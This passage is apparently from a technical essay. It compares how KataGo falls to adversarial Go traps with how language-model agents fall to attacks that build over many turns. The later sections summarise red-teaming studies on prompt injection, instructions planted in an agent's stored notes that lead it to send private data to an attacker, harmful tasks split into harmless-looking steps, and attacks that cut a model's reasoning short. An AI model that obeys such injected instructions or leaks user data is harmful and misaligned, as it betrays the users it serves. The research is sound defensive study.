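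Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are poorly suited to learning a general rule for ladders and memorise particular situations instead. A human beginner understands the rule after a few examples.

### KataGo's ladder reader

KataGo's network receives the board as a set of grids, each marking the points that have some property. In the version that Wu describes, four of the 18 grids concern ladders. Three mark the stones that a ladder could capture, with one grid each for the current position, the position one turn earlier and the position two turns earlier. The fourth marks moves that would catch the opponent's stones in a ladder. Ordinary program code produces these marks, so the network doesn't have to learn to read ladders.

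Searching a ladder takes very little computation. In the example, a ladder search could try both of Black's possible ataris on each turn. The wrong one fails as soon as White replies, so the search would examine only about 125 positions to find the capture on ply 63. Real ladders have a few more options to check, such as the defender capturing one of the attacking stones.

The network receives the search's result as input along with the positions of the stones, so its first evaluation can account for a capture sixty plies away. It still has to learn whether the capture is worth making.

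Wang's team consider the ladder problem solved in KataGo, while other programs can still misread ladders even with thousands of visits per move. Wu's experiments don't isolate the ladder reader's contribution, because they removed the ladder inputs together with all the other Go-specific inputs, including liberties, and two small endgame adjustments. Without all of these, KataGo needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength.

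### How hard ladders can be

Crâşmaru and Tromp (2001) proved in *Ladders Are PSPACE-Complete* that deciding whether a ladder works is, in general, a PSPACE-complete problem. This means it is among the hardest of the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. No known method solves PSPACE-complete problems with running time limited in the same way.

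The theorem covers arbitrary positions on boards of any size, as does Lichtenstein and Sipser's earlier proof, in *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard*, that finding the winner of a Go position is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. These results describe how the work can grow as the board gets larger. They don't show that any particular ladder on a 19-by-19 board is hard to read. An ordinary ladder is easy because it hardly branches, but a ladder-reading program that stops after a fixed number of positions could fail on a contrived one that offers real choices at many turns.

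### Counting liberties in a capture race

Looped groups often die in a capture race, or semeai, where two neighbouring groups can't both live, so each player tries to capture the other's group first. *Semeai 101* (antti, 2021) gives an example in which both groups have four liberties and whoever moves first wins.

Suppose the two groups share no liberties and every move fills one of the opposing group's. If the group of the player to move has *a* liberties and the opponent's has *b*, the player would capture on ply 2*b* − 1 and the opponent on ply 2*a*. The player therefore wins the race if *a* is at least *b*.

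Suppose the race is between KataGo's loop and the adversary's group inside it, and each has four liberties. If KataGo moves first, it captures on ply 7. If it plays elsewhere, the adversary captures the loop on ply 8, which is close to the average distance in the attacks that beat KataGo at ten million visits.

If the network counts the loop's liberties more than once, as Wu suggested, it might find eight instead of four. KataGo would then appear able to play elsewhere four times and still win the race. KataGo's liberty inputs wouldn't correct this error, because they mark only stones with one, two or three liberties and so don't distinguish a group with four from one with eight.

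Real races can be more complicated. The two groups may share liberties, and a player who fills a shared liberty also removes one from their own group. Sometimes neither player can do this without losing their own group, so both groups survive in a standoff called seki. Eyes and preparatory moves also change the count.

In *Race to Capture*, Müller began a formal theory of these fights and developed an algorithm for basic types, which he tested successfully against leading Go programs of the time. A later paper, *A Generalized Framework for Analyzing Capturing Races in Go*, extended the theory and discussed using upper and lower bounds on liberty counts, which can settle a race without an exact count. For example, if one group has at least seven liberties and the other at most five, the first group wins even if its owner moves second.

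In *On Semeai Detection in Monte-Carlo Go*, Graf, Schaefers and Platzner tried to detect and analyse capture races during a Monte Carlo search. Monte Carlo Go programs were known to handle these races badly, especially several at once, because judging some groups requires long lines of correct play.

### Proving that a group lives or dies

More general solvers work on life-and-death problems, in which one player tries to save a group and the other tries to kill it. Unlike MCTS-Solver, a life-and-death solver can stop when the group dies, because it only has to determine whether the group survives.

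Relevance zones let such a solver ignore most of the board. *A Local-Pattern Related Look-Up Table* (2022) defines a relevance zone as an area that is enough to guarantee a win. Any position with the same stones inside the zone and the same player to move is also won, whatever lies outside it.

Suppose the solver proves that White's group lives after Black plays in a distant corner, and the relevance zone contains 20 points. White's method then works against every other Black move outside the zone, so the solver only has to check Black's moves inside it. The solver derives the zone from the proof, so nobody has to guess in advance which points matter.

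*A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games* (2021) reports one run of 32 problems in which the solver proved none without relevance zones and about a dozen with them. In total, relevance-zone search solved 68 of 106 problems from a book by the Go grandmaster Cho Chikun. The other 38 remained unsolved, even though the problems specified which group to examine.

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined the solutions to seven of Cho's problems. For two, the solvers found answers that differed from the book's. The solvers also misjudged the values of rare patterns, a weakness that resembles KataGo's. But a bad estimate should mainly delay a solver's answer, since a completed proof doesn't rely on the estimate.

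### A local search for looped groups

KataGo could run a similar search on its own large groups. On each turn, the search would check whether the opponent could capture a group if KataGo played elsewhere. If so, it would look for a move that prevents the capture.

If each turn has six relevant points, an eight-ply search has 6^8, or about 1.7 million, lines. A search with a billion visits, about 600 times as many, failed to save KataGo, but it had to cover the whole board.

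Six is an assumption, not a measurement, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Relevant points per turn | Lines at 8 plies | With alpha-beta at its best | Lines at 11 plies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 511 | 4.2 million |
| 6 | 1.7 million | 2,591 | 363 million |
| 10 | 100 million | 19,999 | 100 billion |

The last column matters because eleven moves is only about one standard deviation above the mean for the traps that beat KataGo at ten million visits.

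ELF OpenGo's game engine takes about 1.2 microseconds to play a move on its internal board. At that speed, a search that tries every line with six points per turn, about two million moves in all, would take about 2.4 seconds. It wouldn't need a neural network if it only checked whether the group had been captured. KataGo could do this once per turn, but doing it at each of 1,600 positions in a search would take over an hour. The ladder reader can run on every position because it has much less to examine. A local search would need good move ordering or relevance zones to do the same.

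### What the local answer leaves out

A ladder starts with a group that has only one or two liberties, so it is easy to identify which groups a ladder reader should check. A looped group may have many more liberties when KataGo gets its last chance to save it. Checking every large group would be safer but slower. KataGo could skip groups that are "pass-alive", meaning that the opponent could not capture them even with unlimited moves in a row. It already identifies these groups exactly, but many groups that are safe in practice don't meet this strict test.

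The search also has to include every useful defence. If it leaves out a move that captures some of the surrounding stones, it may raise a false alarm. Responding to a false alarm wastes a move, which matters little when KataGo is far ahead but could lose a close game. If the search leaves out one of the attacker's moves, it may miss the capture.

Ko makes the local answer depend on the rest of the board, because the winner may be the player with more threats elsewhere. An outside move can also threaten two groups at once. Each is safe on its own, but KataGo can't save both. Wang's team replaced one game in their samples because it contained an unusually complicated triple ko.

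Even correct local answers don't determine the best move. Shih and colleagues found that their solver tended to make a group live directly when a human would look for a way to keep more territory. Combining the answers can also be hard. Wolfe's *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard* proves that endgames can be PSPACE-hard even when living stones separate all the contested areas and each area has a fairly small game tree. As with ladders, the theorem concerns boards of any size.

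### Blocking the passing attack

A dedicated check also protects only against the weakness it was designed for. Wang and colleagues' first adversary exploited KataGo's decision to pass, which had nothing to do with ladders or loops. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. People would normally agree that those stones were dead and remove them. Under the computer rules in use, the stones stayed on the board unless KataGo's surrounding territory was pass-alive, and they kept KataGo from scoring the empty points around them.

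KataGo, playing without search, estimated that it was ahead by 134.5 points on average and passed. The adversary passed too and won by an average of about 86 points. KataGo had trained under the rules used in these games, and the team had switched off its optional features for human-style scoring.

The team blocked the attack by letting KataGo pass only when it had no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. The rule made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play, where it won 461 of 1,000 games against an unmodified copy when both used 2,048 visits.

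The passing attack took only 20.4 GPU-days to train, about 1 per cent of the computation used for the cyclic attack that followed it. Blocking the easy exploit therefore made the next one take more computation to train, but much of the increase came from training against a version of KataGo that used search.

The rule also introduced a weakness. In a seki, the right move may be to pass, because whoever plays there first loses stones. In one of the team's examples, the original KataGo, using 128 visits, passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the protected version has to play into the seki and loses by 25.5. Another adversary, which started from an early KataGo network, learned to set up such positions consistently. It beat the protected KataGo but lost to the original.

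## Language models that reason longer

Each solver in the last section solves one fixed problem, and a programmer decides in advance when to run it. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it can select which problems to work on. Given a Go position, it could write that a group is surrounded, count the group's liberties and conclude that it needs a defensive move. Developers can also let the model reason for longer, much as KataGo can be given more visits.

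Longer reasoning often improves a single difficult decision. There is much less evidence that it helps with traps that take effect many moves later. In the board games researchers have tested, language models mostly look only a few moves ahead.

### Written reasoning compared with tree search

A Go program plays every move of a line on an internal board, so the final position is always correct. A language model usually has to track the stones in its own text, and one misplaced stone can make the rest of the line wrong. Another weakness is that the model judges the lines it proposes. KataGo has a similar weakness, but its search can at least continue a line until stones are captured.

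Written reasoning also covers far fewer positions than tree search. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave language models Go life-and-death problems and converted each written answer into a tree of the moves and verdicts it contained. On the hardest problems in the test, Kimi-K2.5 wrote about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which yielded a tree of 27 nodes. A plain Monte Carlo search with 200 playouts built a tree of about 11,000 nodes.

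Kimi therefore used about 1,200 tokens per node. The last section's eight-ply search, with six relevant points per turn, has 1.7 million lines, so it would take at least two billion tokens at that rate. A model can't write out a tree search that large, so it has to replace most of the search with a general idea or run it as a program.

Counting liberties is a promising general approach to looped groups. If KataGo's network counts the same liberties repeatedly around a loop, a model would avoid the error by listing the empty points next to the group and counting each one once. But a model can apply a concept too readily. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested a version of LoGos, a language model built to recommend and explain Go moves. When LoGos labelled a move as atari, it tended to favour that move, even where the reference evaluation disagreed.

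A model that can run code could write the eight-ply search itself, but it would still have to suspect that the group was in danger while there was time to save it.

### Go problems and four-in-a-row

Bai and colleagues tested models on 600 problems in three tiers of difficulty. The models either chose the first move from four options or had to find it unaided. The table gives the percentage of correct first moves.

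| System | Easy, four options | Easy, unaided | Hardest tested, four options | Hardest tested, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 80 | 65 | 33 | 19 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52 | 28 | 34 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | 17 | 34 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39 | 16 | 32 | 6 |
| Monte Carlo search, 200 playouts | 33 | 5 | 22 | 1 |
| KataGo, 200 visits | 97 | 49 | 58 | About 42 |

On the hardest problems, the language models scored only slightly above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Gemini-3.1-Pro beat KataGo on the easy problems when both had to find the move unaided. KataGo may have lost points there by choosing moves elsewhere on the board, since it plays to win the whole game.

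The team reserved its harder problems for future models, apparently including the deepest tier, which has solutions of up to 37 moves. Solutions in the hardest tier it did test seem to average 6.6 moves, about the length of the cyclic traps that beat KataGo. The written lines typically reached a depth of four or five.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote about five times as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3.2, which does not reason at length, and scored about the same. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't show what extra length would do for either one. In failed attempts, the models often left the correct move out of their reasoning or checked it only shallowly, much as Monte Carlo search can neglect a critical reply. They also misread the board and lost track of the stones.

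In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on the lines of play they write out. They used four-in-a-row, in which players place pieces anywhere on a 4-by-9 grid and win by lining up four. They ran a tournament of 1,404 games between 27 models, then analysed 9,696 reasoning traces from the 14 models whose reasoning they could read in full.

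On average, these models looked between 1 and 3.5 plies ahead. Earlier research put human players at four to six plies, but that research inferred the players' search depth from their moves, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. GPT-OSS-120B built larger search trees and won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium. Across the models, however, the win rate depended on how many first moves a model considered, and depth didn't help predict it once the team had accounted for that number.

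Chen's team then compared two formulas for predicting each model's move. One scored only the position immediately after each candidate move, and the other carried values back from the end of every written line by minimax. The shallow formula predicted better for every model. It alone was right on 1,236 turns, compared with 512 turns where only the minimax formula was right.

Finally, the team deleted parts of the reasoning of three models and had them choose a move again. Removing the conclusion and everything about the chosen move changed the choice on 32 to 60 per cent of turns, depending on the model. When the team put back only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed on 2.5 to 4.5 per cent of turns. Putting back the deeper analysis as well made almost no further difference.

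A model could therefore write out the line that leads to a loss and still play the losing move, which minimax would rule out. But the experiment averages over all turns, and perhaps few turns in an ordinary game depend on a deep line. A short paragraph about a move may also include a judgment the model reached by looking further ahead.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) looked for foresight in models' internal activations instead of their text. Five guesses based on the activations included the correct token more than half the time for each of the next two tokens of reasoning. Accuracy fell for later tokens, and longer foresight appeared only in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern. The test measures how far ahead a model plans its own text, which may differ from how far it looks ahead in a game.

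Chess tests add little evidence about how language models handle long traps. *LLM CHESS* (2025) found that many models could not consistently beat an opponent that moved at random, and *ChessQA* (2025) limited its puzzles to fewer than six plies. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may look further ahead.

No one appears to have published tests of reasoning models on KataGo's cyclic positions. For a direct test, researchers could give a language model the positions in which KataGo had its last chance to save its group, then compare short and long reasoning, with and without the ability to run code.

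### Traps just beyond the lookahead

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026; not the team that attacked KataGo) proves a result that closely resembles the horizon effect. Suppose a task lasts *H* steps, and an agent compares actions by their total reward over the next *k* steps. At each choice, a good path and a decoy both give no reward for *k* steps. On the next step, the good path gives a reward *R* and the decoy still gives nothing.

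The two paths look equal to the agent, so a tie-break decides. In the proof, the tie-break always favours the decoy because it looks more attractive at first. By the time the reward would come within *k* steps, the agent is already on the wrong path. The paths then rejoin and the choice repeats, so the agent misses *R* a total of (*H* − 1)/(*k* + 1) times, rounded down. With 21 steps and a lookahead of four, it misses four rewards.

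An agent that looks five steps ahead would collect every reward in that example, but it too would fail on a slightly longer version. The example is a worst case, like the chain that delays Monte Carlo search.

The researchers also tested agents that answer questions by following links through a database of facts. They added traps, which were first steps that scored well immediately but led to poor results.

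| How the agent chose | Fell for the trap at the first step | Recovered after its first error |
|---|---|---|
| Best-looking next step | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Several partial paths, ranked by the same step-by-step scores | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search, with a new search after each step | 17.8% | 29.7% |

Following more paths did not help with the traps because the agent still ranked the paths by their immediate appeal. The paper concludes that reasoning is not planning, but it tested mostly Llama models and GPT-4o, which do not reason at length. It also assumes that a reasoning model picks each action by a local score, but a model that writes out several futures and compares them does not have to work that way.

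One of the paper's results weakens its conclusion. On a set of simulated household tasks, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting succeeded 77.4 per cent of the time, compared with 77.8 per cent for the best agent with explicit search and 61.3 per cent for a simple prompted agent.

### A single hard decision

Longer reasoning might help with one hard decision, with a danger that builds over many turns, or against an opponent who adapts to the model. Evidence for one of these benefits doesn't establish the others, and most of the evidence concerns single decisions.

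In January 2025, OpenAI published *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, by Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues. They varied how much the models o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned before answering, without training them against the attacks. In the simplest tests, a model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a passage that an attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one.

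For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate in these tests tended towards zero as the model reasoned more. Much the same happened when a model answered questions from a web page that contained hostile instructions. The decline was not always steady. When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack also failed when the model reasoned very little, probably because it couldn't do the extra calculation.

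Longer reasoning helped much less with requests for harmful information when it was unclear what the rules prohibited. An attacker could usually find a version of the request that was arguably acceptable, and more reasoning doesn't resolve ambiguity in the rules. Attackers could also try to make the model reason less, and o1-mini was considerably more vulnerable to this than o1-preview. Developers could detect this attack by monitoring for unusually short reasoning.

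In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (July 2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 smaller open models. They set budgets from 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. They made a model answer at once if it reached its budget and prompted it to continue if it stopped early.

With the largest reasoning budget, QwQ-32B ignored hostile instructions in about 75 per cent of cases, up from 35 per cent with the smallest. Its success rate at protecting secret information rose from about 60 to 80 per cent. As in OpenAI's study, extra reasoning made little difference to how models handled harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70 per cent of them at every budget.

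The results reversed when Wu and colleagues counted harmful or secret content anywhere in the reasoning as a failure. By this measure, one model's robustness to hostile instructions fell from about 90 per cent to below 20 per cent as its reasoning budget grew. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to write something it shouldn't. If each token carried a risk of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure would be about 1 per cent over 100 tokens and 80 per cent over 16,000.

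A model that writes out a hostile instruction may be doing so only to reject it. Exposure to such instructions matters most when an attacker can read a secret in the reasoning, or when the model can use tools before it finishes reasoning. In the second case, a bad intermediate step can do harm that the final answer can't undo.

Longer reasoning also can't make up for evidence that a model never collects. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping agents on simulated websites that promoted products other than the best one for the user. On a site with about 70 products per task, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product 51.7 per cent of the time at low reasoning effort and 90 per cent at high effort. GPT-5.5 improved from 11.7 to 50 per cent between low and medium effort, then stopped improving.

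The team then gave GPT-5.6-Sol, at high effort, a catalogue of 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. It found the best product 90 per cent of the time when the site did not promote other products, but never in 50 attempts when it did. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought something acceptable. A procedure that made the agent fix the user's goal before browsing and check its decision before buying raised its success rate to 80 per cent. The model evidently could find the product but had stopped looking too soon.

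### Danger that builds over many turns

OpenAI's study and the July reply both evaluate what the model writes in response to the attack, so neither tests harm that arrives many steps later. In the closest test, an OpenAI model reads a series of web results with hostile instructions in the last one, but the harm would still appear in the model's next answer.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, tested gradual attacks on agents in 644 cases across 28 simulated environments. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The "Injection" column covers attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads, and the next column covers harmful tasks split into steps that each look harmless.

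| Agent | Injection in one message | Gradual injection | Harmless-looking steps | Average of five gradual attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9 | 93.1 | 96.3 | 81.5 |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7 | 86.8 | 90.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 79.9 | 94.1 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1 | 21.5 | 94.6 | 60.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0 | 43.1 | 95.9 | 53.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 73.3 | 28.9 |

The paper reports an average of 69.9 for GPT-5.1, but the five results it lists for the model average 60.2. The team had checked that GPT-5.1 consistently refused the harmful tasks when shown them in full, yet most attacks that split a task into steps succeeded. Like KataGo during the encirclement, the agent can judge each step safe and still miss where the sequence leads.

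The gradual injections also adapted to the agent's responses, while the single message was fixed, so the difference between the first two columns doesn't come from time alone. Jiang and colleagues did not vary how long the agents reasoned, so their results show that gradual attacks work, but not whether longer reasoning would stop them.

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) comes closer to testing that. The researchers put an attacker's instruction in the agent's stored notes before the agent began an ordinary email task. Under one set of restrictions on the agent's tools, every model tested sent private data to the attacker in at least 76 per cent of runs. o3 and o4-mini did not do consistently better with high reasoning effort than with low. But because the instruction was there from the start, the agent had no earlier chance to notice the danger building.

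How a model reasons may matter more than how long it reasons. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested conversations that move gradually towards a harmful request. The original DeepSeek-R1 models gave harmful replies in 52.5 per cent of cases, while versions trained to follow a different reasoning structure did so in 15 per cent. The retrained models identified the risk and refused while the conversation was still shifting. This is the best evidence here that a model can detect a gradual danger in time by reasoning, but the improvement came from new training, not from giving the same model longer to reason.

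Noticing a danger early doesn't guarantee a safe decision either. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) studied agents that encounter hostile instructions during a task. When Qwen3-8B didn't reason, the outcome was largely fixed by the time it had read the instruction, but more of the decision happened later when it did. Discussion of the instruction appeared early in the reasoning in most runs that ended in obedience and in nearly half of those that ended in resistance.

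### An opponent who adapts

OpenAI's study included an automated attacker that learned from its failures and had up to 25 attempts. More reasoning by the model reduced the attacker's success on mathematics problems and clearly defined rules, but not on ambiguous requests. In another part of the study, 40 people attacked o1-preview without knowing how much it was reasoning. On average, they needed 11 attempts to make it break the rules at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest.

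Attacks that people had found at other reasoning levels worked 36 per cent of the time at the lowest level and 19 per cent at the highest. Extra reasoning made new attacks harder to find and old ones less likely to work, but it did not stop either kind.

Longer reasoning helped less against an attacker that had trained on its target. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack a series of other models, ending with GPT-5.6-Terra. On one benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 19.4 per cent of the time when GPT-5.6-Terra used low reasoning effort and 17.6 per cent when it used high effort. With ten attempts, the rates were 48.4 and 43.6 per cent. The researchers did not retrain the attacker for each effort level, so one trained against high effort might do better.

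*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped most when a model was already fairly robust, and proposed that the benefit grows as an attack more closely resembles the training data. This is broadly consistent with *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, in which extra search still gave retrained KataGo only a weak defence against unfamiliar loops.

No published study of language models appears to replicate the experiment in which KataGo's adversary learned to set longer traps. Such a study would train separate attackers against models that reason briefly and models that reason at length, on tasks where the harm comes several steps after the last chance to prevent it. It could measure whether longer reasoning stops the attacks or just leads the attacker to plan further ahead.
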